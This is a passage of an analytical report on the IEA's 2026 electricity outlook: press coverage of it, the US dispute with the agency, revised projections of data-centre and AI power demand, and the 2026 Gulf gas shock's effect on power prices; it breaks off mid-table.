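Most of the new evidence still comes from models. In February, Duke's Nicholas Institute (2026) published a follow-up study finding that modest cuts in electricity use at peak hours could greatly reduce the need for new power plants. The savings could reach tens of billions of dollars over a decade, although the institute calls its results illustrative.

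Adoption has been slower. In June, data-centre companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia have formed an alliance to promote flexible sites (*Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers*, 2026). OpenAI is testing a programme in Georgia to reduce data-centre demand at peak hours (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*).

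Batteries may make it easier for data centres to keep a promise to cut their demand. The IEA said in April that data centres could contain 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth sudden swings in the power used by AI chips. It advised grid operators to offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand. PJM, a US grid operator, already needs customers to do this more often than in rare emergencies. By 15 October, it had called on customers in its general demand-response programme on nine days in 2026.

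## Press coverage and the US dispute with the agency

The IEA announced *Electricity 2026* with a press release about rising demand and the need for grids and flexibility. The release listed data centres last among four causes of growth, after industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning. It left out the estimate that data centres would account for about half of the growth in US demand, so reporters had to take that figure from the report itself.

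### What the headlines were about

Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026), published the same day as the IEA report, opens with data centres' share of US demand growth. It then turns to global growth, for which it gives a mix of causes and "no single reason". The article keeps the US and global findings separate, but someone who read only the first lines would not learn that data centres matter much less elsewhere. The IEA had already put the US share at almost half in April 2025, ten months earlier, as the American Public Power Association reported at the time.

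Reuters gave data centres less prominence. Its story, *Global electricity demand surge forecast by IEA* (Crellin, 2026), began with world demand, renewables and nuclear power, and listed data centres alongside industry, electric vehicles and cooling. Reuters also reported that renewable generation would grow by 1,000 TWh by the end of 2030. The IEA expects roughly that much growth every year, so the Reuters figure is about five times too low.

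Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) also starts with demand, then moves to renewables overtaking coal. None of the outlets discussed here put that shift in its headline, although the IEA described it near the top of the press release.

Trade publications emphasised the parts of the report most relevant to their readers. Argus Media, a commodity news service that reports coal prices, focused on coal in *Coal's share in global generation mix to slip* (2026), while Balkan Green Energy News led with renewables and nuclear power reaching half of generation. Latief's *IEA urges grid and flexibility plan to meet electricity boom* (2026), written for the power industry, stayed closest to the press release. Electrek, which covers electric vehicles and clean energy, said that grids "can't keep up", and the International Institute of Refrigeration highlighted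 cooling.

The Indian magazine Down To Earth listed data centres ahead of electric vehicles and cooling in the headline of its article *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The article's section on India is about cooling and peak loads, which matter far more there than data centres.

Some writers confused the American and world figures. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*, a blog post from an engineers' society, cites the IEA's forecast for world demand and attributes the "tremendous increase" to AI data centres, and only secondarily to electric cars, machines and heating. Data centres account for less than a tenth of that increase.

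PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026) credits AI and data centres with ending the stagnation of electricity demand in rich countries. The claim has some basis, since the IEA made a similar link in 2025, but at the time the agency expected data centres to provide only a little over 20% of demand growth in advanced economies. PV Tech also writes that data-centre demand will more than double, "from 206TWh to over 460TWh". Those numbers must be five-year increases, because data centres already used 485 TWh in 2025.

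### The phrase "fastest in 15 years"

The IEA compared its forecast for world electricity demand with the previous decade. Its press release mentions 15 years only once, as the length of the stagnation in advanced economies, so the claim that world demand will grow at its fastest pace in 15 years does not come from the release.

The phrase probably combines those 15 years with descriptions of earlier forecasts. BusinessGreen's headline on an earlier IEA update referred to the fastest growth in almost two decades, and Holder's *'Towards an electric future'* gave the period as 17 years. In February 2025, the IEA's *Growth in global electricity demand is set to accelerate* described "its fastest pace in recent years". Five months later, the IEA's *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds* used the more careful "one of the fastest sustained paces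 in over a decade".

In *Global electricity demand set to surge in the next three years*, Jaffe (2026) wrote on 17 February, after the new report came out, that demand would grow at its "fastest pace in years" for the rest of the decade. But the article's figures, including growth of nearly 4% a year through 2027, are from the 2025 edition.

The phrase "fastest in 15 years" is wrong if applied to single years, because demand grew by 4.4% in 2024, more than the forecast average of 3.6%. That average is also below the "close to 4%" in the previous edition. The two forecasts cover different periods and define demand differently, so the IEA did not necessarily become less optimistic, but it did not raise its expectations in the new report either.

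### Few direct uses in US politics

*Electricity 2026* seems to have played little part in US political debate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke at length in Paris about the IEA less than two weeks after the report was published, but his reported remarks were about net zero. Technology companies and utilities do not seem to have made much public use of the report either.

The clearest American use of the report was the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*, which highlights the forecast that nuclear power and renewables will together reach half of world generation. That is a flattering way to present nuclear power, which is forecast to supply less than a fifth of the combined total in 2030. Semafor connected the report to the Trump administration's efforts to keep coal plants open, without arguing for or against them.

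Other IEA publications drew more political attention. In April, Fortune (2026) cited a later IEA review in calling data centres the largest contributor to growth in US demand and a "lightning rod" for public anger. Fortune called this "energy demand", but the growth rates it gave, 2% in 2025 and 2.8% in 2024, are for electricity. In November, *IEA Energy Report Finds Crisis Unleashed by Trump's Iran War* (2026), from the left-wing outlet Common Dreams, criticised Trump's war on Iran, but its source was the *World Energy Outlook*.

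The February forecast's US demand figures support the administration's case for more power plants, while its solar figures support the administration's opponents. Both parties could have used the forecast, but Americans already had more detailed numbers from the EIA, the Berkeley laboratory and grid operators. Disputes over power bills also depend on local costs, which national totals do not show.

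### Wright's threats to leave

Wright, a former gas executive, first threatened to pull the US out of the agency in 2025. Natter (2025) reported in *US Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green-Leaning Energy Forecasts* that Wright considered its forecasts too optimistic about the move away from fossil fuels. Wright said he would rather reform the agency than withdraw.

In July 2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cancel US funding for the IEA (Dabbs, 2025, *House appropriators look to cancel funding for IEA*). The committee wrote that the agency had "abandoned objectivity" and pursued "politicized information to support climate policy advocacy" (quoted in IENE, *House Republicans Move to Pull Funding for International Energy Agency*). The bill also had to pass the Senate, where it would have required some Democratic votes.

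In November 2025 the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario in its *World Energy Outlook*, after five years without it, and softened its message that oil demand would soon peak. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, said the scenario's return reflected political and economic uncertainty, not US pressure, according to Energy Connects' *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy*. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave Birol credit for the change but wanted further changes.

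He explained what he wanted in Paris on 17 February 2026, the day before the agency's ministerial meeting. Le Gentil and Camut (2026), in *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*, quote him as saying that "leftist fantasies" could only distort the work of a data agency. He called the net-zero scenario ridiculous and said it would never happen. He also praised the earlier IEA as a "fabulous international data recording agency", so his complaint was about its climate work, not its statistics.

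### The February 2026 ministerial meeting

At the meeting, Wright gave the agency about a year to drop its support for net zero. The Washington Examiner's *Chris Wright gives IEA one year to ditch ‘net-zero’ climate agenda* reports that he also pressed other ministers to put oil and gas ahead of renewables.

European ministers played down the threat. Roland Lescure of France said the two countries had enough shared interests to work on, including nuclear energy. Sophie Hermans of the Netherlands, who chaired the meeting, said the difficulty of the climate goals was no reason to leave. IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026) reports that Birol declined to comment on the demand to drop the net-zero scenario but said people around the world considered the agency's data reliable.

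Carbon Brief, citing Bloomberg, noted that for the first time in nine years the ministers did not issue a joint communiqué. Hermans published a chair's summary instead. Giordano (2026) pointed out in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* that the summary's listed priorities did not include climate change, which ministers had put first two years earlier.

However, "erasing" is too strong a word. In the IEA (2026) summary, a large majority of ministers stress the need for an energy transition to combat climate change. They also ask the agency to keep working on renewables, efficiency and emissions "in line with the IEA's current focus". The United States kept climate off the list of priorities but did not persuade most members to end that work.

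The summary also shows how much members rely on the agency's electricity research. Ministers called on the agency to keep producing frequent data on AI, and wanted better measurement of AI's energy use.

### Membership and funding in December 2026

The United States is still a member of the IEA. The website for the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) listed it among member countries in November. Evans reports that this edition still contains the net-zero scenario, so the agency has not met Wright's main demand. His deadline falls around February 2027. In September he repeated that the United States would either reform the IEA or leave it, and that he strongly preferred reform.

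The US government also still uses the agency for its original purpose. In October the IEA said it would complete the release of the last 100 million barrels of oil that members had agreed to in March. *IEA speeds up oil stock release to curb global fuel prices* (Merino, 2026) reports that the agency sped up the release after US pressure. Such releases give the US government, which wants cheaper petrol, a practical reason to stay in the agency.

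Reports vary widely on how much the United States pays the IEA. In February, Reuters put US dues at about $6 million a year out of a $22 million budget, or 27%, and in September it put the US share of funding at around a quarter. Plumer (2026), in *U.S. Tells International Energy Agency to Drop Its Focus on Climate Change*, put it at around 14%.

The figures probably differ because they include different things. The IEA's total budget was €77.9 million in 2024, so the $22 million is probably only members' regular dues. The US contribution of $6 million, about €5.1 million at the time, would be less than 7% of the total budget, and the 14% may include voluntary US contributions. If the United States left, the agency would lose a large part of its regular income but a smaller part of its total budget.

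Congress could still cut US funding for the IEA. In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 35–27 for a 2027 spending bill that would end US contributions to several international climate and environment organisations, according to E&E News' *Committee OKs funding bill with Venezuelan oil, Gulf of Mexico amendments*. It is unclear whether the IEA is among these organisations. The full House has since taken up the bill, but Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). That makes a later cut less likely, though Congress may have less say over US membership than over funding.

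### The case against the agency and the case for it

The critics' best argument is that the agency's outlooks could discourage investment in oil that turns out to be needed. Plumer notes that energy companies and investors often cite its reports in their long-term planning. If an outlook shows oil demand peaking within a few years, a bank may refuse to finance an oil field that needs 20 years of sales to pay for itself. If demand then keeps growing, there will be too little oil and prices will rise. For five years, the *World Energy Outlook* also had no main scenario limited to policies already in force, so readers could not easily see what would happen if governments failed to carry out their plans.

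This could have happened, but the size of the effect is hard to establish because oil prices, interest rates and climate laws also influence investment, and large companies make their own forecasts. The Current Policies Scenario is not neutral either, since, as Evans points out, it effectively assumes that governments everywhere abandon the policies they are still preparing.

The agency's defenders can reply that its members need this analysis. Many have net-zero targets, and the net-zero scenario shows how much they would have to build and how quickly. The scenario can be useful even if the world doesn't reach net zero. Removing it would not improve the agency's oil statistics, and would take away work that most members want. The IEA's record on electricity doesn't show a consistent green bias either, since it has repeatedly underestimated solar power and repeatedly expected emissions to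 stop rising too early.

### Which complaints apply to the five-year forecast

Bloomberg Government's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026) traces the recent criticism to the agency's long-term scenarios. Most of it therefore does not apply to *Electricity 2026*:

| Complaint | Does it apply to *Electricity 2026*? |
|---|---|
| The net-zero scenario is unrealistic | No, the report is a forecast and does not use that scenario |
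| The agency dropped its Current Policies Scenario for five years | No, this concerned the *World Energy Outlook* |
| The agency expected oil demand to peak too soon | Hardly, since oil generates less than 3% of the world's electricity |
| The agency expects fossil fuels to decline too quickly | Yes, for coal |
| Climate work distorts the agency's data | Possibly, but critics would need to show errors in the figures |

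Even the complaint about fossil fuels applies only partly to the February report, which forecasts growth in gas-fired generation and already accounts for the Trump administration's policies against renewables.

The critics have a stronger case on coal because the IEA expects coal-fired generation to fall only slightly by 2030. If generation were about 5% higher than forecast, it would not have fallen.

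## New estimates of data-centre demand from April 2026 on

Two months after *Electricity 2026*, the IEA published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, in which Spencer and Singh updated the agency's data-centre figures. They estimate that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and project about 950 TWh for 2030. This projection is almost the same as the agency's from a year earlier, although technology companies had greatly increased their spending in the meantime.

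Spencer and Singh thank staff from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, among other reviewers, for comments on drafts. They also thank Jonathan Koomey, lead author of the 1999 memo that corrected Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use.

### Consumption in 2025 and 2030

| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 224 | 426 | 202 |
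| China | 102 | 117 | 277 | 160 |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 114 | 42 |
| Rest of the world | 63 | 72 | 128 | 56 |
| World | 416 | 485 | 945 | 460 |

The United States accounted for almost 60% of the world's increase in data-centre demand in 2025, but is expected to account for 44% of the increase to 2030, because growth picks up in China. The new estimates hardly change data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand forecast in February, which remains about half in the United States and under a tenth worldwide. In July the IEA named data centres, air conditioning and industry as the main sources of growth in US electricity demand in 2026.

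The study's tables give 945 TWh for 2030, which its text rounds to 950 TWh. In *The IEA Weighs in*, a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report mistakes the change from 945 to 950 for a small upward revision.

AI-focused data centres used about 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Spencer and Singh expect their consumption to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. On those figures, AI-focused sites would account for about two thirds of the growth in data-centre demand to 2030. Conventional data centres would account for the rest, and would still use slightly more than half of the total in 2030.

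### Why the projection hardly changed

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They planned to increase that by 75% in 2026, to about $715 billion. By comparison, the entire US energy sector invested less than $600 billion in 2024.

Spencer and Singh put the cost of the data centres in the old projection, the Base Case, at $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. The five companies' plans for 2026 come to a little over 90% of that average. The comparison is rough, because other companies also build data centres and some of the five companies' $715 billion pays for other things. Still, it suggests that most of the jump in spending was already needed for the old projection to come true.

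Part of the money also pays for higher prices, as the price of memory chips rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, so $715 billion would buy 14–18 GW.

The projection is also less sensitive to spending plans because the IEA bases it on server shipments, and a company that orders more servers than factories can make has to wait for them. In the Base Case, yearly shipments of AI chips rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, in line with the computer industry's forecasts.

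The agency changed its other three cases much more than its central one:

| Case | 2030, as projected in 2025 (TWh) | 2030, as projected in 2026 (TWh) | 2035, as projected in 2025 (TWh) | 2035, as projected in 2026 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | 1,719 | 1,637 |
| Base | 946 | 945 | 1,193 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | 972 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | 707 | 942 |

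Spencer and Singh lowered the Lift-Off case because shortages make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. In the tables, 2030 consumption in the Headwinds case is 25% higher than in the 2025 report, although *The IEA Weighs in* calls the Lift-Off change the only significant revision and Spencer and Singh describe the two lowest cases as largely unchanged. Spencer and Singh explain that the two lowest cases now depart from the Base Case later because companies are investing heavily and people are adopting more energy-intensive kinds of AI.

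The gap between the highest and lowest cases for 2030 has shrunk from 595 to 175 TWh. If the new range replaced the old one and the rest of the February forecast stayed the same, world electricity demand would grow by 3.5–3.6% a year. US demand would grow by about 1.7–2.1% a year, compared with 1.4–2.6% under the old range.

In June, slides on Spencer and Singh's work still put the outlook to 2030 close to the 2025 projection, and again attributed this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply.

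### Less energy per task, but heavier tasks

A simple question to a chatbot uses very little electricity. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to its Gemini model, and OpenAI reports 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Spencer and Singh calculate that even at 1 watt-hour each, 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year. That is less than 1% of data centres' electricity consumption.

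The energy needed for a given AI task has also fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the twelve months to May 2025. Better chips explain only a small part of this, because the best ones do 30–40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. Researchers estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Together these two improvements cut energy per task a little less than fourfold a year.

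The rest has to come from how companies run their models. They can process many requests at once, store results they need repeatedly, use less precise arithmetic and send easy questions to small models. A company that has already done most of this will find further savings harder, so a tenfold yearly fall may not last.

Other uses of AI need far more energy than a short text answer. Generating a detailed image may take ten times as much, and a video hundreds or thousands of times as much. Reasoning models go through many intermediate steps before they answer. AI agents call a model repeatedly to plan and carry out tasks with several stages, and may run for a long time without anyone waiting for the result.

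Spencer and Singh estimate that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours per text answer, while an agent with reasoning uses about 50 watt-hours per task, or 1,000 times as much. They counted only the AI chips' electricity and assumed that the agent calls the model four to six times. Real agents vary widely, so the figure shows only the order of magnitude.

The following invented example shows how a service's total consumption can rise while each task becomes much more efficient:

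| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Energy per text query | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh |
| Agent tasks | none | 2% of requests, at 30 Wh each |
| Daily use for text queries | 300 MWh | 88 MWh |
| Daily use for agent tasks | 0 | 1,800 MWh |
| Total daily use | 300 MWh | 1,888 MWh |

Consumption rises more than sixfold. If people had only asked three times as many text questions, it would have fallen by 70%. Agents handling about one request in 430 would be enough to keep it at 300 megawatt-hours. But if every task became ten times more efficient again in the third year, people would have to use the service ten times as much to keep consumption from falling.

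The 2025 figures suggest a similar shift towards heavier use. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity while the energy needed for a given task fell at least tenfold, so they must have done about 15 times as much work. The major AI companies reported only three times as many active users, which implies about five times as much work per user. This estimate is crude because these data centres also train new models.

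Nobody outside the companies can check it properly. Those that publish their energy use per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among training, video, agents and other work. Spencer and Singh do conclude that running AI models now takes more energy than training them.

Data-centre buildings are also becoming more efficient, though more slowly. Average power usage effectiveness improves from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030 in the Base Case. Without that improvement, data centres would use about 65 TWh more in 2030. Much of a site's efficiency depends on its location and cooling system, which are expensive to change later.

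### Memory chips and turbines

The tightest limit on new AI servers in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and Spencer and Singh expect them to have more than 1,000 gigabytes by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' in late 2025.

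A new memory factory takes about two years to open, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts estimate that current production can supply at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. In the Base Case, manufacturers add around 20 GW a year by 2030, which leaves a little room for faster growth.

The war in the Middle East added another risk by disrupting the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to cool their equipment and for which they have no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks damaged its plants. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced chips and bought more than half of their helium from Gulf suppliers. They have drawn on stocks and other contracts to keep producing.

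Power equipment is scarce too. Buyers wait two to three years on average for transformers and around five for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by about 70% in 2025, and American buyers ordered around 54 GW. Since they accounted for a little over 40% of the market, worldwide orders were roughly 130 GW, more than twice the 50–60 GW that the leading manufacturers can make in a year.

Data centres caused only part of this rush. About 10% of the American orders were specifically for data centres, and another 24 GW were in states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Buyers outside the United States also ordered a third more turbines than in 2024, and in most of their countries data centres add little to demand. Some companies ordered early because they feared even longer waits.

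Manufacturers are expanding carefully after years of weak orders. Siemens Energy plans to raise its yearly capacity from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–2030 without enlarging its factories. GE Vernova is aiming for 24 GW by 2028. This caution would leave them with fewer idle factories if AI spending collapsed, but it makes developers wait longer.

### Money and local opposition

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres from their own earnings. Their planned spending for 2026 would use up almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more. AI companies that normally hold plenty of cash issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

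Investors had become more cautious by then. Between March and October 2025, the stock-market value of newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle more than doubled. By February 2026 they had lost almost all of that gain, and the value of the largest technology companies had stopped growing. The value of chipmakers kept rising, helped by the memory shortage. Investors seem to have doubted profits from data centres more than demand for the equipment inside them.

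Local opposition is harder to measure. In the second quarter of 2025 it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth about $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, but the delayed projects may still go ahead, perhaps elsewhere. Opposition has not stopped the boom. Late in 2026 developers planned to start another $160 billion of US projects in a single quarter, amid efforts to pause or ban construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

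In China, senior government officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects.

### Why on-site gas plants need spare turbines

Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building power plants on their own sites, known as behind-the-meter generation. They plan more than 100 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. One data centre in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines, then cut back when it received a 150 MW grid connection.

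A gas turbine can run for only 85–95% of the year, because it needs maintenance and sometimes breaks down. Data-centre operators usually want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year, so the site needs spare turbines.

Suppose a data centre always draws 1 GW, and its owner buys 100-megawatt turbines that each work 95% of the time. If the turbines fail independently, the site will be short of power for the following time each year:

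| Turbines | Total capacity | Time short of power each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | about 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

With ten turbines, all must work at once, which happens only 60% of the time. Sixteen meet the target because any six can be out of service. Spencer and Singh similarly find that developers need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre draws, depending on the size of the turbines and the reliability they want. Turbines that work only 85% of the time raise the necessary capacity by another 25–45%.

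If the gas pipeline fails, all the turbines stop, including the spares, so the owner also needs stored liquid fuel or separate diesel generators. On-site plants are also slow to respond to sudden changes in demand. Demand at one AI training site rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a fast-starting gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output, so batteries have to supply the difference.

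All this makes on-site power expensive. In the United States it costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines run 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. A developer may still accept the higher price if opening a year earlier is worth the extra cost, but the wait for turbines is five years, so an on-site plant may not save any time.

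Few of the planned plants are close to opening. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to track 63 of them, almost all in the United States, with a total capacity of 50 GW. By February 2026, builders were preparing the ground for 10% of that capacity and had put up visible structures for another 11%. Together, these shares had risen from 7% a year earlier to about a fifth. The completed share had stayed at about 5%, and work on the remaining three quarters had not begun.

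Spencer and Singh expect 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants to be running worldwide by 2030. Because some of that capacity would be spare, the plants would supply only 9–20 GW of demand. In the United States they would cover 6–13% of the growth in data-centre capacity, so most new sites would still depend on the grid.

### Project lists and official targets

Developers' plans imply much more growth than the IEA expects, but they show only what developers intend to build. In Texas, requests to connect large loads, about three quarters of them from data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, or 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

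These totals make no allowance for projects that are never built or data centres that are only partly filled, so they are not comparable with the Base Case, which adds 112 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide between 2025 and 2030.

The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but in the Base Case, capacity in Europe as a whole grows by only about 60% by 2030, from 17 to 27 GW. The Commission's figure is a policy goal that covers fewer countries and may extend beyond 2030. Even so, the IEA evidently does not expect the EU to be on course to meet it.

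The Base Case looks too low for the Middle East. It projects that the region's capacity will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 GW by 2030, while developers have proposed almost 10 GW. A single 1 GW site running at the region's average load factor would use about 4 TWh a year, more than the 3 TWh projected for the entire region. War may stop many of these projects, since attackers have already targeted data centres there. But the low projection probably also reflects how coarsely the IEA divides servers among regions. This kind of error hardly changes the world total, but it matters greatly when planning one country's grid.

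### Reasons to expect more or less than 950 TWh

The best argument that the IEA's forecasts are too low is that even in its highest case, data centres' electricity consumption grows more slowly than it did in 2025. Consumption grew by 17% that year, compared with an average of 14% a year to 2030 in the Base Case and 16% in Lift-Off. If it kept growing by 17% a year, data centres would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in any of the four cases.

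The companies' spending supports this argument. If the five largest spenders kept their budgets at $715 billion a year until 2030, they would spend $3.6 trillion, nearly the cost of the Base Case. Further increases, plus spending by Chinese and smaller companies, could pay for faster growth, provided equipment prices stop rising. The memory shortage should also ease once new factories open. If manufacturers then shipped 5 GW more AI servers a year than in the Base Case from 2028 to 2030, data centres would use roughly 80 TWh more.

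AI agents could create the demand for those extra servers, because a company can run thousands of them overnight, whereas chatbot use is limited by how many answers people can read in a day. Spencer and Singh themselves think consumption could be higher than projected, though mainly after 2030.

Another uncertainty is how intensively data centres use their equipment. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, found that large American sites drew an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity. The IEA assumes that such sites will draw 51% of their installed capacity in 2030. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because a site's equipment may have a higher combined rating than its grid connection. If part of the difference reflects heavier use, the same number of servers will use more electricity than the IEA expects.

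The main arguments for a lower figure concern efficiency and finance. Energy use per task is falling so quickly that total consumption will grow only if people keep finding much heavier uses for AI and are willing to pay for them. The IEA's High Efficiency case cuts consumption in 2030 by only 8%, which is small compared with recent savings. But companies have so far used those savings to offer more AI, and cheaper tasks may encourage people to use it more.

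Doubts among investors may be the greater threat. Companies that build with borrowed money depend on lenders, who could lose confidence long before 2030 if AI services earn too little. Companies would probably keep using the servers they already had, so electricity consumption would be more likely to level off than to fall. Yet in the new Headwinds case, consumption still grows by 11% a year. If annual growth halved from its 2025 rate to 8.5%, consumption in 2030 would be about 730 TWh, well below all four cases.

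Duplicate connection requests are a weaker objection to the IEA's projection, because the IEA's model does not count them. The projection would have a similar weakness only if companies were ordering more servers than they need, as some buyers may be doing with turbines, and manufacturers were treating those orders as real demand.

The projection is more likely to be far too high or too low after 2027. Until then, the memory shortage limits how far consumption can exceed it, and the spending companies have announced for 2026 makes a sudden halt less likely. By 2028 new memory factories should be open, and investors will know more about what the first trillion dollars spent on data centres has earned.

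## The gas supply shock of 2026 and the revised forecasts

About a month after the IEA published *Electricity 2026*, a war in the Middle East cut off a large part of the world's traded gas. The agency's electricity demand forecast barely changed in the first year, but its forecasts for gas, coal and emissions changed more.

### What happened in the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Ships normally carry about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) through it. Exporters cool the gas to about −162°C, which turns it into a liquid with roughly a 600th of the volume, so that tankers can carry it between continents. Qatar, one of the largest exporters, has no pipeline to its customers in Europe or East Asia, so its LNG has to pass through the strait.

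After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz fell so much that the world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its LNG supply, according to the IEA. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose to their highest levels since the energy crisis of 2022–23. A cease-fire did not end the disruption. In spring, Daily Sabah's *IEA 2026 Review* (2026) described the strait as still partially closed, and Evans called the crisis "ongoing" as late as 4 December.

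By mid-November, the Gulf's lost gas deliveries had reached 60 billion cubic metres, according to the Reuters story *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* in The Jerusalem Post. That much gas contains around 600 TWh of heat, about half of which efficient gas plants could turn into electricity. That 300 TWh is about 4% of the world's annual gas-fired generation, or 1% of all electricity generation. The power sector lost less than that because some of the gas would have heated homes or run factories, and other exporters increased their output. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) says new supplies, particularly from North America, eased the shortage.

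### From the gas price to the power price and coal use

In most wholesale electricity markets, generators offer their power at about what it costs them to run. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first, continues until supply meets demand, and pays every accepted generator the price of the last offer accepted. That offer often comes from a gas plant, so when gas becomes more expensive, the price rises for all the power sold in that hour, including power from wind and solar farms.

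This example uses an invented market with 12 GW of gas plants and 6 GW of coal plants. After using all its wind and solar power, the market needs 10 GW from these plants. The gas plants turn 50% of their fuel's energy into electricity, and the coal plants turn 40%. Coal costs €12 per megawatt-hour of heat, and generators pay €70 per tonne of CO2 they emit.

| | Before the shock | After the shock |
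|---|---|---|
| Gas price, per MWh of heat | €30 | €45 |
| Running cost of a gas plant, per MWh of electricity | €92 | €122 |
| Running cost of a coal plant, per MWh of electricity | €97 | €97 |
| Plants running | 10 GW of gas | 6 GW of coal and 4 GW of gas |
| Market price of electricity, per MWh | €92 | €122 |
| CO2 emissions per hour | 4,500 tonnes | 7,500 tonnes |

The gas price rises by half and the power price by a third. Coal plants that were slightly too expensive to run are now the cheaper choice, so all of them run. Emissions rise by two thirds although electricity use does not increase.

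In practice, countries switch from gas to coal less completely. They need idle coal plants to switch, and much of Europe has closed its own. If many countries switch at once, coal also becomes more expensive, which narrows the price gap between the two fuels. Even so, several Asian and European countries burned more coal in place of gas in 2026, according to the IEA.

### Why prices rose in Europe and Japan but not in the United States

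Average wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter of 2026 moved very differently from one market to another:

| | Change from the second quarter of 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | up more than 30% | LNG imports |
| Japan | up more than 30% | LNG imports |
| India | up less than 10% | LNG plays a small part in power generation |
| United States | about the same | domestic gas |
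| Australia | down about 45% | more renewables and batteries |

Japan buys almost all its gas as LNG, and the EU has relied on LNG far more since it lost most of its Russian pipeline supplies. A tanker can usually go to whichever buyer pays most, so European and Asian buyers were bidding for the same reduced number of cargoes.

The shock has so far had little direct effect on the cost of powering American data centres. American power plants burn domestic gas, and the terminals that export it were already running close to capacity, so foreign buyers could not quickly bid up its price. This protection will gradually weaken as new terminals open. US wholesale electricity prices have risen over 2026 as a whole, but the EIA attributes the increase mainly to extreme weather, most of it outside the second quarter.

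Australia also exports LNG, but the IEA attributes the country's lower prices to changes in its power system. Solar and wind farms generated more, and batteries supplied some of the evening peak that gas plants used to meet, so gas set the price less often.

Prices swing widely within each day, which the averages don't show. During the European heatwaves in June, the gap between midday and evening prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several markets. Solar farms push the midday price down, sometimes below zero, while more expensive plants set the price after sunset. On such a day, a 100-megawatt battery that can run for two hours could earn about $120,000, before losses, by charging at noon and selling in the evening.

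In Spain, wholesale prices were negative for 17% of hours (about 740) in the first half of 2026, up from 10% in 2025. The share was around 20% in California and South Australia. It fell from about 6% to 2% in Sweden and Finland, where both generators and consumers had become more flexible.

### The February forecast and the July update

The IEA's July update includes the effects of the shock. The table compares its forecasts with those in *Electricity 2026* by the IEA.

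| | February: yearly average, 2026–2030 | July: 2026 | July: 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
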